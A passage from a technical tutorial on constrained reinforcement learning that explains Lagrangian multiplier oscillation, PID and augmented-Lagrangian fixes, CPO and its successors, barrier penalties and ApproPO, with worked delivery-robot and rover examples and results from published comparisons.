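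The theory requires λ to change slowly, so the policy may break the limit for a long time before the penalty takes effect. When ICLR Blogposts' *Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* rebuilt Tessler and colleagues' algorithm with PPO, λ had to change faster than the policy, which violates the theorem's assumptions. This is probably because PPO's small steps weaken the effect of any given λ. Training still produced a robot that walked within its torque limit.

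### Why the cost swings around the limit

PPO changes the policy gradually, so the cost tends to oscillate smoothly instead of flipping. Let p be the robot's share of fast trips. The penalised return is 6 + 4p − 0.5λp, plus a term without p, so gradual learning gives

rate of change of p = a(4 − 0.5λ)

rate of change of λ = b(0.5p − 0.2)

where a and b are the two learning speeds. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

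acceleration of p = −0.25ab(p − 0.4)

This is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction, except that the share of fast trips can't go below 0% or above 100%. The share swings around 40% and never settles. λ keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so it is highest just as the cost falls back to the limit. The penalty is then much too strong, and the cost keeps falling.

Stooke and colleagues found swings or overshoot in most of the environments they tried. They recognised the pattern from control engineering, where an *integral controller* responds only to accumulated past error. If the controller is poorly tuned, its output lags the error by a quarter of a cycle, as λ lags the cost here. Unlike in the two-route example, curvature in the return and cost can damp the swings, so they may eventually die out.

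Raising λ's learning rate made the swings smaller and shorter in tests, but very high rates reduced the return. When a simulated four-legged robot had to press buttons while avoiding hazards, the high rate made λ jump between extremes in response to noise, so in many rounds the robot learned little about the task.

### Adding proportional and derivative control

Stooke and colleagues' remedy is a *proportional-integral-derivative* (PID) controller, a standard tool in engineering. It computes λ from three quantities:

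Δ = J_C − d

I ← max( 0, I + Δ )

D = max( 0, J_C − previous J_C )

λ = max( 0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·D )

The proportional term Δ responds to the present excess, the integral term I to the accumulated excess, and the derivative term D to a rising cost, even while it is still below the limit. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the original update.

Suppose I is 8, K_I is 1, and K_P and K_D are both 10. If the cost rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the original rule raises λ to 8.1, while the PID rule raises it to 10.1. If the cost then falls to 0.25, which is still above the limit, the original rule raises λ to 8.15, while the PID rule lowers it to 8.65 because the cost is already falling. In the spring equation, the proportional term adds −0.25·a·K_P times the speed of p, which acts as friction.

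On the button task, with limits from 50 to 200, a proportional term removed the swings that the original rule produced and kept the return high. Stooke and colleagues also varied K_I over a wide range in four environments. In all four, the proportional term reduced total violations during training for most settings, which makes K_I easier to choose. A derivative term prevented overshoot and slowed the rise of the cost towards the limit, which would give someone monitoring a real robot more time to intervene.

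Later comparisons are less favourable to the PID rule. *Saute RL* found no significant difference between it and the ordinary multiplier update, even after considerable tuning. With a simulated car, the PID rule had a lower average cost, 13.7 against 16.7, but the cost that only 1% of episodes exceeded was higher, 83 against 64. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) compared the two rules on eight tasks, with two limits per task and ten runs for each setting. Neither rule was consistently better, and the ranking depended on both the task and the limit.

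They attribute this to the slope of the graph of best return against cost, which they estimated by training with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10. A small error in cost changes the return a lot where the graph is steep and very little where it is flat. The slope often varies within a single task, so a test at one limit is weak evidence of how a rule will perform at another.

The controller is harder to tune when there are several costs. *LOCU* (2026) tested PID settings like those in Stooke and colleagues' study on a task with several constraints, and only a narrow range around K_I = 0.001 kept the costs fairly steady near their limits. Giving every state its own multiplier, as *Feasible Actor-Critic* does with a neural network, can also make the swings worse. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one reason is that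 the network generalises from a hazard to the safe states around it and penalises them too.

Researchers are still proposing new rules for λ. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that also estimates outside disturbances to the cost and compensates for them. The original and PID rules are special cases of this method. For a fixed policy, the Lagrangian is a straight line in λ, so minimizing it exactly puts λ at zero or at the highest value allowed. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) replace the line with a function that can have its minimum in between. Their method met its limit on average cost in all six settings they tested.

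### Guarantees for the final policy

PID control can damp gradual swings, but it doesn't guarantee that the final policy meets the limit. A mixed policy has a guarantee, but it requires storing every policy from training, and the one drawn for a given episode may far exceed the limit. The goal of recent theory is therefore *last-iterate convergence*, in which the final policy is itself nearly optimal and nearly feasible.

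One way to achieve this is the *augmented Lagrangian*, an old method from optimisation that Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, apply to reinforcement learning. It adds a squared penalty. Near or above the limit, the policy maximises

J_R − λ(J_C − d) − (β/2)(J_C − d)²

while a policy whose cost is far enough below the limit incurs no penalty. The weight on cost is then λ + β(J_C − d), which responds at once to a violation, much as the proportional term does.

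In the two-route example, the squared term makes the objective curved in p, so each λ now has one best p. With β = 40 and λ = 0, the best p is 80%, where the excess cost is 0.2 and the weight on cost is 40 × 0.2 = 8. Lu and colleagues then raise λ by half of β times the excess cost, which is 20 × 0.2 = 4 here. The next policies take the fast route 60%, 50% and 45% of the time, and the excess cost halves each time. By the tenth round it is 0.0004, and the robot has a single policy that randomises correctly. A larger β enforces the limit more strongly but makes each policy harder to compute accurately.

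The proof covers problems small enough for the policy to store one probability per state and action, and extends to a simple class of policies with hand-chosen features. Reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁶ policy updates, so halving the error could take 64 times as many. The proof also assumes that any state could be the starting state, which is rarely true of a robot. On larger simulated control tasks, where the proof doesn't apply, the method performed about as well as PPO-Lagrangian.

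Later in the year, the same group removed the condition on starting states in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The paper adds a bonus for randomness to the reward, equal to τ times the entropy of the policy's action choices. With τ = 0.1, the delivery robot's share of fast trips falls smoothly from 92% to 8% as λ goes from 7.5 to 8.5. The original update with a step size of 1 then settles at λ = 8.08, where the share is 40%. Once λ has settled, the algorithm fixes it and trains the final policy. The bonus leaves only one best policy, which removes the earlier problem that the right weight may not pick out the right policy.

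If the algorithm updates the policy once per change in the penalty weight λ, the number of updates needed to reach an error of ε grows like 1/ε³·⁵, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many. If it solves for the policy almost exactly each time, the growth is 1/ε², so halving the error takes 4 times as many. These rates are upper bounds for small or simply parameterised problems, and a neural network may behave differently.

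Lu and colleagues demonstrated the difference on a choice between two actions. One earned all the reward, and the limit required choosing the other at least 70% of the time. An ordinary multiplier method kept oscillating for 1,000 rounds, while theirs converged to the correct split. Their algorithm also pulls λ slightly towards zero with strength μ, so it settles where the cost exceeds the limit by μλ. With μ = 0.001 and λ = 8, the excess is 0.008. If that is too much, the designer can lower the limit by the same amount.

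### Signs of trouble during training

If **λ grows without end**, the limit may be impossible to meet. A designer who knows one safe policy can calculate an upper bound on the best value of λ. The bound is the highest possible return minus the safe policy's return, divided by how far the safe policy's cost is below the limit. For the delivery robot, this is (10 − 6)/0.2 = 20. Because the safe policy shows that the limit can be met, a λ that stays far above 20 probably means that the policy has failed to learn the safe behaviour or is following a guiding penalty that doesn't reduce the real cost. A limit of zero also makes λ keep growing, because the excess is never negative and so the original update can never lower λ.

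Reward scale also affects how quickly λ reaches the necessary value, although Tessler and colleagues describe their method as unaffected by the scale. Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the necessary λ by 10, so the delivery robot would need 267 rounds instead of 27 to reach it. Stooke and colleagues saw such a slowdown in their experiments and corrected it by rescaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient. Learning was then nearly identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

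When λ stays at zero, the limit may be loose enough that the best unrestricted policy meets it. But the cost signal may also be missing, or the limit may be on the wrong scale. For example, if someone compares an average cost per step, which is at most 1, with a limit of 25 per episode, λ will never rise. Even when zero is correct, λ may have to rise from zero late in training if the agent discovers a more rewarding but riskier strategy.

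In the code that ICLR Blogposts published, the update for λ subtracts a variable named after λ where the formula has the limit. If that variable does hold λ, the update only moves λ towards the average cost, and the limit has no effect. A quick way to check is to change the limit and see whether that affects λ.

If the cost swings around the limit, plotting it with λ can reveal the cause. When λ peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost, the controller is responding too late, and a proportional term or a different learning rate may help. When λ jumps irregularly from one round to the next, the cost estimates are probably noisy, and the remedy is more episodes per round or a lower learning rate. Smoothed training curves can hide both problems. In the two-route example, the average cost over any five consecutive rounds after the climb is exactly 0.2, although no policy in those rounds has that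 cost. Designers therefore have to freeze the policy they intend to deploy and measure its cost on new episodes.

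## Enforcing a limit at every policy update

In the usual multiplier method, the penalty starts at zero and rises only after the robot has broken the limit. That is acceptable in a simulator, where a crash hurts nobody and only the final policy matters. A robot that learns in a factory can injure someone at any stage of training, so every policy it runs should respect the limit. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) uses the term *safe convergence* for respecting the limit by the end of training and *safe exploration* for respecting it throughout.

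Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) for safe exploration. At each update, CPO searches for the best policy that is close to the current one and has a predicted cost within the limit.

### Predicting a policy's cost before running it

The obvious way to find out a new policy's cost is to run it, but a safe learner has to know the cost beforehand. CPO predicts it from data that the current policy, π_k, has already collected. The prediction starts from an exact relation:

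J_C(π) = J_C(π_k) + (average of A_C over the states π visits and the actions π takes) / (1 − γ)

Here A_C is an action's cost advantage under π_k. The data come from running π_k, so CPO uses the states π_k visits in place of those π would visit, which are unknown. The resulting error is negligible for a tiny change in the policy but may not be for a larger one, because a car that corners a little faster may end up on parts of the road where it has never driven.

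CPO therefore restricts each update to a *trust region*, the set of policies whose average KL divergence from π_k is at most δ. The idea comes from trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an algorithm without cost limits. CPO adds the limit, so each update has to

maximise the average of A_R over π's actions

subject to predicted cost ≤ d and average KL(π‖π_k) ≤ δ

Achiam and colleagues set δ to 0.01 in their tests. By Pinsker's inequality, each update can then change the probability of any group of actions by at most √(δ/2), or about 7 percentage points, averaged over the states π_k visits.

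### One update, step by step

A neural network has too many weights for an exact solution. Within a small trust region, however, the reward and the predicted cost change almost linearly with the weights, and the KL divergence is almost quadratic. If x is the change in the weights, the problem becomes

maximise g·x subject to J_C(π_k) + b·x ≤ d and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ

where g and b are the gradients of the reward and the predicted cost, and the matrix H describes how quickly the KL divergence grows in each direction. When both constraints are active, the solution has the form

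x = t H⁻¹(g − λb)

The multiplier λ sets the weight on cost and t sets the length of the step. However many weights the network has, only these two numbers remain to be found, and with a single cost there is a direct formula for them. Each update has four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and estimate its cost, g, b and H.
2. Check whether any change inside the trust region brings the predicted cost within the limit.
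3. If so, solve for λ and t and compute x. If not, take a *recovery step* along −H⁻¹b, which lowers the cost as fast as possible and ignores the reward.
4. Run a *line search*, which tests the proposed change on the recorded data without the linear and quadratic approximations, and shortens it if it fails.

Suppose a robot's policy has two weights, one for speed and one for clearance from obstacles. Each unit increase in the speed weight raises the return by 7 and the cost by 1. Each unit increase in the clearance weight lowers the cost by 1 and does not change the return. The cost limit is 0.2, and the trust region is a circle of radius 0.1 (H is the identity matrix and δ is 0.005).

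| Current cost | λ | Change in speed | Change in clearance | Change in return | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0 | +0.10 | 0 | +0.70 | 0.18 |
| 0.18 | 3 | +0.08 | +0.06 | +0.56 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 3.5 | +0.07 | +0.07 | +0.49 | 0.20 |
| 0.30 | 7 | 0 | +0.10 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.40 | recovery | −0.07 | +0.07 | −0.49 | 0.26 |

The multiplier λ depends only on the current situation, so if the cost jumps from 0.08 to 0.30, λ goes from 0 to 7 in one update, whereas an ordinary multiplier would rise gradually. If the cost is 0.40, no change inside the circle can bring it down to the limit, because the largest possible reduction is 0.14.

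With real networks, each quantity is an estimate. The network for the four-legged Ant robot has about 4,500 weights, so H would have about 20 million entries. CPO approximates H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b with the conjugate gradient method instead of computing H⁻¹. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, list three sources of error: the conjugate gradient approximation, random variation in the sampled episodes, and the linear and quadratic approximations. The line search can correct only for errors that are detectable in the old data.

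A policy that breaks the limit also stays in use until the next update. Each batch for the Ant's circle task had 100,000 steps, so such a policy would run for about 200 episodes of 500 steps before it was corrected.

### What the worst-case bound guarantees

Achiam and colleagues prove that if a feasible update exists and the algorithm solves the trust-region problem exactly, the next policy satisfies

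J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions. With δ = 0.01, a discount factor of 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the permitted excess is 0.1414 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.0001, or about 140. But if each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so even a policy that is unsafe at every step satisfies the bound. At the discount factor of 0.995 that Achiam and colleagues used in their tests, the permitted excess is 563 and the highest possible total is 200.

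The bound is this loose because the proof assumes that small changes in action compound over time. It allows the distribution of visited states to shift by up to γ/(1 − γ) times the 7-point change in action probabilities, which is 7.0, although the largest possible shift is 1. If ε really were 0.1, the exact relation above would give a much tighter bound, with one update raising the cost by at most ε/(1 − γ) = 10. But nobody can measure ε during training, because it is a maximum over all states, including those the robot has never visited.

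A smaller trust region tightens the bound. With δ = 0.0001 and the other numbers unchanged, the permitted excess falls to 14. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that does guarantee the limit, by adding the worst-case error to the predicted cost. With the same numbers, a policy whose cost is 1 below the limit could then move by a KL divergence of only about 5 × 10⁻⁷ if its predicted cost stayed the same, which is 20,000 times smaller than a trust region of 0.01. They chose the trust region because such small steps would be impractical.

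The theorem shows that smaller updates have a smaller worst-case excess, and the excess doesn't accumulate because each bound starts again from d. At practical settings, it doesn't guarantee that a robot is safe during training. It also covers only the expected discounted cost, and it doesn't apply when the current policy is so far over the limit that no feasible update exists, which may be the case for a randomly initialised network. *Safe, Trust Region Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* notes that methods with constraint guarantees often still break their limits during training or deployment.

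### The Circle and Gather experiments

Experiments are therefore needed to show whether CPO keeps to its limits. Achiam and colleagues tested it on two tasks, the circle task and gathering apples among bombs. A simple point-shaped robot and the Ant did both, and a humanoid did only the circle task. The limits ranged from 0.1 bombs per episode for the point robot to a discounted cost of 10 for the Ant and the humanoid on the circle. TRPO, which ignored the cost, broke the limits, so the limits did restrict what the robots could do.

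Achiam and colleagues mainly compared CPO with a method that updates its multiplier, λ, gradually. They gave that method the same trust region and line search as CPO, so the two differed only in how they chose λ. For the gradual updates, they used the better of two learning rates, 0.01.

CPO approximately enforced the limit in every test, and with the point robot its cost settled almost exactly at the limit. The multiplier method usually ended with a feasible policy, but its cost often went too high or too low during training. On the Ant's circle task, its cost stayed close to the limit until about update 350, when the robot learned to run. The cost then spiked because running required a much larger λ than the method had reached. CPO had no such delay, and its better control of the cost didn't reduce the return.

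A cautious designer might start λ high and let it fall. When Achiam and colleagues started it at 1,000 with the point robot, the limit held, but the return could be substantially lower because λ falls slowly under the update rule. On the circle task the limit was 5, so even a policy with no cost would lower λ by only 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 per update, and λ would take 20,000 updates to reach zero. A high starting value also doesn't prevent later spikes, since the robot may discover a riskier strategy after λ has fallen.

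These results are good evidence that solving for λ afresh removes the delay. However, except in the point robot's gathering task, the curves show the cost plus a safety margin, which is the quantity CPO was limiting. The multiplier method was also basic, without the PID control that came later, and CPO did poorly in the later Safety Gym benchmark.

CPO also needed some tuning of the setting that controls how much weight its cost advantage estimates give to costs recorded far in the future. At the highest value, the estimated cost gradient for the Ant and the humanoid was far too large, which led to unsafe steps. Achiam and colleagues chose 0.5 after a search, although 0.92 worked nearly as well.

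### Projection onto the feasible set

CPO's recovery step gives up reward to lower the cost. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) replaces it with a two-stage update. The first stage is an ordinary TRPO step that ignores the limit. The second moves the resulting policy to the nearest one whose predicted cost is within the limit.

In the two-weight example, the first stage always raises speed by 0.10. If the cost was 0.18 before the update, the projection changes the update to +0.06 for speed and +0.04 for clearance. The return rises by 0.42, less than CPO's 0.56, because the nearest feasible point is not the feasible point with the highest return in the trust region. If the cost was 0.40, the projection changes the update to −0.05 for speed and +0.15 for clearance. The predicted cost then reaches 0.20 in one update, whereas CPO needs two,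 and the return falls by only 0.35.

But this second change has a length of 0.16, which is outside the trust region of radius 0.1, so predictions about it are less reliable. The theory shows the same trade-off, since the worst-case bound matches CPO's if the starting policy is feasible, but otherwise its δ grows by a term proportional to the square of the violation.

Yang and colleagues compared the two methods on the circle and gathering tasks and on two traffic-control problems. At the same return, the projection method had 66 times less violation than CPO on the point robot's circle task and 15 times less on its gathering task. Across all the tasks, it averaged 3.5 times less violation and about 15% more reward. Later results are mixed. Zhang and colleagues point out that the projection method didn't consistently beat CPO. In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained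 Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey found that it achieved high returns with some running and navigating robots but struggled to find a policy within the limit.

A limit of zero makes recovery especially difficult because CPO may do nothing but reduce the cost for many updates in a row. *SB-TRPO* (2025) requires each update to achieve only a fraction of the largest possible cost reduction, and uses the remaining freedom to raise the return. With a fraction of 1, the method is the same as CPO. If the two-weight robot had a limit of zero and a cost of 0.40, a fraction of one half would raise speed by 0.03 and clearance by 0.10. The cost would fall to 0.33, compared with 0.26 under CPO, but the return would rise by 0.18 instead of falling by 0.49 as it would under CPO.

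### First-order versions

Zhang and colleagues avoid the matrix H altogether. Their method, FOCOPS, first asks what the best update would be if the policy could be any table of probabilities. The answer has a formula:

new π(a|s) = π_k(a|s) · exp( (A_R − λA_C) / τ ) / Z(s)

Z(s) makes the probabilities in each state add up to 1, and τ controls how far the policy moves. A network usually can't represent this policy exactly, so FOCOPS trains the network to approximate it by gradient descent on the KL divergence between the two. It skips states where the network has already moved too far from the previous policy.

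Suppose the delivery robot takes its fast route half the time and its slow route the other half. The fast route then has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 0.25. With τ = 1.5, the update raises the fast route's share to 79% if λ is 4, leaves it at 50% if λ is 8, and lowers it to 21% if λ is 12.

In theory, FOCOPS would solve for λ and τ at each update, and the ideal policy would then have the same worst-case bound as CPO. In practice this takes too much computation, so Zhang and colleagues fix τ and adjust λ gradually from the measured cost. FOCOPS thus returns to the kind of multiplier that CPO was meant to replace, but limits its effect by keeping policy updates small.

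It still did well on the circle task, here with a limit of 50. The table shows the average return over ten runs after 10 million steps.

| Robot | CPO | TRPO with a multiplier | PPO-Lagrangian | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 391 | 417 | 637 | 966 |
| Humanoid | 671 | 698 | 1,025 | 1,106 |

Every average cost was between 47.9 and 50.4, so the higher returns did not come from ignoring the limit. Even PPO-Lagrangian, which has no special protection during training, had a far higher return than CPO. However, these figures are from the end of training, and CPO's main advantage was supposed to be its behaviour before then.

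### Penalty barriers

Another group of methods builds the limit into the objective. A *logarithmic barrier* adds a term such as 0.4 · ln(d − J_C) to the return. This term falls toward minus infinity as the cost J_C approaches the limit d, which strongly discourages policies from exceeding the limit but also changes which policy is best. With this term and a limit of 0.2, the delivery robot would take the fast route 30% of the time, for a cost of 0.15, although the best feasible share is 40%.

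A one-sided penalty avoids this bias. Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization, from 2022, subtracts

κ · max( 0, predicted cost − d )

There is no penalty below the limit. If κ is larger than the correct multiplier, which is 8 for the delivery robot, the policy that maximizes the penalized objective is also the best policy that meets the limit. The drawback is that the objective's slope changes suddenly at the limit. With κ = 10, increasing the share of fast trips raises the objective until the share reaches 40% and lowers it after that, so updates of ordinary size can move the policy back and forth across the limit.

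Hazra and colleagues smooth this change by giving a small bonus for staying below the limit. The bonus levels off so that the robot doesn't become overly cautious. In their tests, a large bonus kept running robots within the limit, while a smaller one led to more reward but frequent violations.

Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, put the barrier in the trust region instead of the reward. In their method, C-TRPO, the distance between policies is the average KL divergence plus a multiple of

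u − ln u − 1

where u is the share of the unused cost allowance that would remain after the update. Using half of the allowance adds 0.19 to this term, using 90% adds 1.40, and using all of it makes the distance infinite. The trust region therefore contains only policies with a predicted cost below the limit. Since the allowance is measured afresh each time, the policy can keep approaching the limit in smaller and smaller steps, without the bias of a fixed barrier. Outside the limit the distance is undefined, so C-TRPO still needs a recovery phase that ignores the reward.

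C3PO, the algorithm in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, approximates C-TRPO with PPO's simpler updates. It applies a penalty when an update would use more than a set share of the remaining allowance. The tests set this share at 5%, so if the cost starts at 5 and the limit is 25, the first update can raise the predicted cost by up to 1 without penalty.

Milosevic and colleagues compared these methods on eight simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25. For each method, the table shows the number of tasks on which the final average cost was below the limit, and the results for a point robot that drives to goals among hazards.

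| Method | Tasks within the limit | Return, point robot | Cost, point robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 3 of 8 | 20.4 | 28.2 |
| C-TRPO | 6 of 8 | 19.3 | 23.3 |
| C3PO | 6 of 8 | 23.8 | 37.9 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 4 of 8 | 9.4 | 22.5 |
| PID multiplier | 5 of 8 | 6.1 | 21.8 |

In two of its five failures, CPO exceeded the cost limit by less than 1, which means little with five runs per task. The task where a simulated car presses buttons is more informative. C-TRPO finished it with an average cost of 34.0 and C3PO with 53.4, although C-TRPO's trust regions are supposed to exclude unsafe policies. The regions exclude policies whose *predicted* cost is too high, so they can still include an unsafe policy if its cost is underestimated.

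### The total cost of training

A method can end training within its safety limit after causing a great deal of harm along the way. In *SHAPO*, Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) therefore judge safe exploration by the total cost of all the policies the robot runs during training, along with the return of the final policy. They also want few episodes with extremely high costs.

Their method changes the gradient that another algorithm uses. It finds a nearby policy that appears to perform worse, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the current policy. This makes the update more cautious about rare actions. In a simplified case where actions follow a bell curve, an unsafe action three standard deviations from the mean has about 30% more influence on the update than usual, and an equally rare safe action has about 24% less.

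Mani and colleagues added this change to CPO and several other algorithms, and tested them on two navigation tasks and two running tasks in which a fall counted as a violation. It improved safety, return or both on every task. Applying the same idea only to the critics did not make exploration safer and could raise the cost, because a critic's training error penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally.

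## Enforcing several limits by averaging policies

Most of the safety limits so far have capped the expected total of a single cost. ApproPO, an algorithm by Miryoosefi and colleagues, handles a more general requirement, that the expected totals of several measurements together lie in a convex set. It trains a series of policies, each for a different reward, and returns a mixture of them.

### Describing the limits as a set

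At each step the agent receives a vector of measurements z, which may include the ordinary reward. The expected discounted totals of these measurements under a policy π form the vector z̄(π), and the goal is to find a mixed policy ψ for which z̄(ψ) lies in the target set C.

If the first measurement is the crash cost, capping it at 0.2 defines a *half-space*, the set of all vectors whose first entry is at most 0.2. Requiring closeness to an expert defines a *ball*, the set of all vectors x with ‖x − μ_E‖ ≤ ε, where μ_E is the expert's feature expectations. A designer who wants both constraints uses the overlap of the two sets.

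A multiplier method can handle any number of half-spaces by adding a weighted cost to the reward for each one. It can't treat the ball this way, because the distance from the expert is not the expected total of any cost per step. Suppose the totals of two policies each lie a distance of 1 from the expert's, in opposite directions. An even mixture of the two policies has the expert's totals, so its distance is 0. If distance were an expected total, the mixture's distance would be 1, the average of the two.

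The designer could replace the ball with an upper and a lower bound on each feature, but these bounds form a box. With ten features and a radius of 1, the largest box inside the ball allows each feature to differ from the expert's by at most 0.32, while a box that contains the ball has corners at a distance of 3.2 from the expert.

Some measures of closeness avoid the problem. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) points out that average disagreement with the expert's actions can serve as an ordinary constraint, because it is a cost per step. Calculating it requires knowing what the expert would do in each state the learner visits.

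### Turning distance into a game

ApproPO looks for the mixed policy whose totals are closest to the set. The distance from a point x to a closed convex set C is

dist(x, C) = max over ‖λ‖ ≤ 1 of ( λ·x − max over y in C of λ·y )

For a direction λ of length 1, the second term is how far the set extends in that direction, and the difference is how far x lies beyond it. The best direction points from the nearest point of the set to x. If x is inside the set, no direction gives a positive value, and λ = 0 gives zero.

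Minimising this distance is a game between two players, like Syed and Schapire's game over reward weights. One player chooses λ to maximise the measured distance, and the other chooses a policy to minimise it. For a fixed λ, the policy affects only the term λ·z̄(π), so the second player has an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward −λ·z at each step, which any standard algorithm can solve.

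Each round has three steps:

1. Train a policy for the reward −λ·z.
2. Run the policy and estimate its totals, ẑ.
3. Set λ ← λ + η(ẑ − y), where y is the point of C furthest in the direction λ, and shrink λ to length 1 if it has become longer.

The third step is *online gradient descent*. After T rounds, the algorithm returns the mixed policy that picks each of the T policies with probability 1/T.

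The averaging works because online gradient descent makes the changing λ score almost as well on average, over many rounds, as the best single direction chosen in hindsight. That direction's average score would have been the distance from the averaged totals to the set. If some policy meets all the limits, the policy player can keep λ's score at or below zero in every round, so this distance is at most the small amount by which λ's average score fell short of the best direction's.

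This version of the update comes from *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Miryoosefi and Jin, 2021). The original ApproPO requires the set to be a *cone*, which contains every non-negative multiple of each of its points. A limit of one crash per hundred kilometres gives a cone, because doubling both the crashes and the kilometres keeps the ratio the same. A limit of 0.2 crashes does not give a cone, and a ball around the expert is not one either. For such sets, ApproPO adds an entry to the measurements whose total is always κ, and replaces the set with a cone that matches it where this entry equals κ.

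### A calculation by hand

Suppose the delivery robot has to keep its expected cost at or below 0.2 while keeping its behavior close to that of a human expert, who takes the fast route on 30% of trips. The expert's features are the share of the trip spent on main roads and the share spent at top speed.

| | Cost | Main roads | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast route | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Slow route | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
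| Target | at most 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

The two features together must be within 0.2 of the target. The routes' features are exactly 1 apart, so a robot that takes the fast route on a share p of trips is |p − 0.3| from the expert. Any share from 10% to 40% satisfies both requirements. The calculation starts with λ = 0, uses a step size of 1 and ignores discounting.

**Round 1.** With λ = 0, all policies earn the same reward, so suppose training returns the fast route, whose totals are (0.5, 0.8, 0.9). Every point in the set also ties for farthest in the direction of λ, so the algorithm may use the one nearest these totals, (0.2, 0.5, 0.5). Subtracting that point from the totals gives the new λ, (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). Its length, 0.58, is the distance from the fast route's totals to the set.

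In **round 2**, the fast route earns −(0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.9) = −0.75, and the slow route earns −0.10. Training returns the slow route, with totals (0, 0.2, 0.1). The furthest point of the set in the direction λ is again (0.2, 0.5, 0.5), so λ becomes (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) + (−0.2, −0.3, −0.4) = (0.1, 0, 0). The average of the two policies' totals is (0.25, 0.5, 0.5), which is just close enough to the expert but exceeds the cost limit by 0.05.

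In a third round, λ penalises only the cost, so the robot chooses the slow route again. The mixture then takes the fast route a third of the time. Its cost is 0.17 and its distance from the expert is 0.03, so it satisfies both requirements.

The weights on the features were positive here because the first policy had more of both features than the expert. If a policy has less of a feature than the expert, that feature's weight can become negative, and the robot then earns a reward for increasing the feature. A multiplier on a cost cap can't become negative.

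### How many rounds the guarantee needs

For a cone, Miryoosefi and colleagues prove that after T rounds

dist(z̄(ψ), C) ≤ smallest possible distance + ( B/(1 − γ) + ε₁ ) / √T + ε₀ + 2ε₁

B is the largest possible length of the measurement vector at one step. The other two terms are errors that extra rounds don't reduce: ε₀ is how far each trained policy may fall short of the best reward, and ε₁ is the error in its estimated totals. If B is 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and both errors are zero, the middle term is 100/√T. Coming within 1 of a set that some policy can reach then takes 10,000 rounds in the worst case, and each round may be a full training run.

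A distance of 1 would also be useless for the rover, since it permits a crash total of 1.2 when the limit is 0.2. By the same formula, coming within 0.02 would take 25 million rounds. But the 100 in the formula is only an upper bound on the length of the vector of totals. A crash that ends the episode can add at most 1 to the crash total. If the vector is never longer than 2, then by the same argument 10,000 rounds are enough to come within 0.02.

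The bound is weaker for a set that is not a cone. If the set's points have length up to 50, κ = 50 is a valid choice, and the published formula then requires about 58 million rounds to come within 1. Most of this increase is unnecessary, because the formula treats κ as a per-step amount that adds up to κ/(1 − γ), although the extra entry's total is only κ. Correcting this reduces the requirement to about 51,000 rounds.

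### The policy cache

Two shortcuts make ApproPO practical. The first is to stop each training run early. When the aim is only to reach the set, each round needs a policy that is good enough for the current λ rather than the best one. In the cone version, this means a policy whose expected reward is at least zero, which exists whenever the limits are achievable. The algorithm stops training once the average reward over the last n episodes is high enough, and uses the same episodes to estimate the totals. If training goes on too long without success, the algorithm reports that the limits appear impossible to meet.

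The second shortcut is a *cache* of all the policies trained so far, each stored with its estimated totals. When λ changes, the algorithm can calculate each stored policy's new reward as −λ·ẑ without running the policy. If one is good enough, the algorithm skips training for that round. Otherwise, it starts training from the best stored policy. In the hand calculation, the third round could have reused the slow policy from the second.

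The cache also helps when the designer uses binary search to find the highest minimum reward that can be achieved. Each attempt changes the target set but not the measurements, so the stored policies remain useful.

### The rover experiment

Miryoosefi and colleagues compared ApproPO with Reward Constrained Policy Optimization, a multiplier method, on a small rover grid. Both used the same underlying learning algorithm, with the learning rates that performed better in a search. Besides the crash limit of 0.2, ApproPO had to keep the reward at or above −0.17. A second version also had a diversity limit, requiring the rover's visit frequencies to be within 0.12 of a uniform distribution over the rock-free cells in the upper-right half of the grid.

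Averaged over 25 runs, both versions of ApproPO met the safety limit and reached a reward similar to the multiplier method's after about 8,000 steps in the environment, roughly as many as the multiplier method needed. The version with the diversity limit also spread its visits more widely, which the multiplier method had no way to require. But the comparison favored ApproPO because its minimum reward of −0.17 was set just below the multiplier method's final result. A designer without that figure would have had to search for a suitable minimum.

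Closeness to an expert was one of the reasons for developing ApproPO, but the experiment didn't test it. The most similar constraint it tested was the diversity limit, which is also a ball around a target. Replacing that target, the uniform distribution, with an expert's visit frequencies would not require a new algorithm. But unlike the uniform distribution, an expert's frequencies have to be estimated from a limited number of demonstrations, and the experiment didn't test how estimation errors affect ApproPO.

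### Unsafe policies inside a safe average

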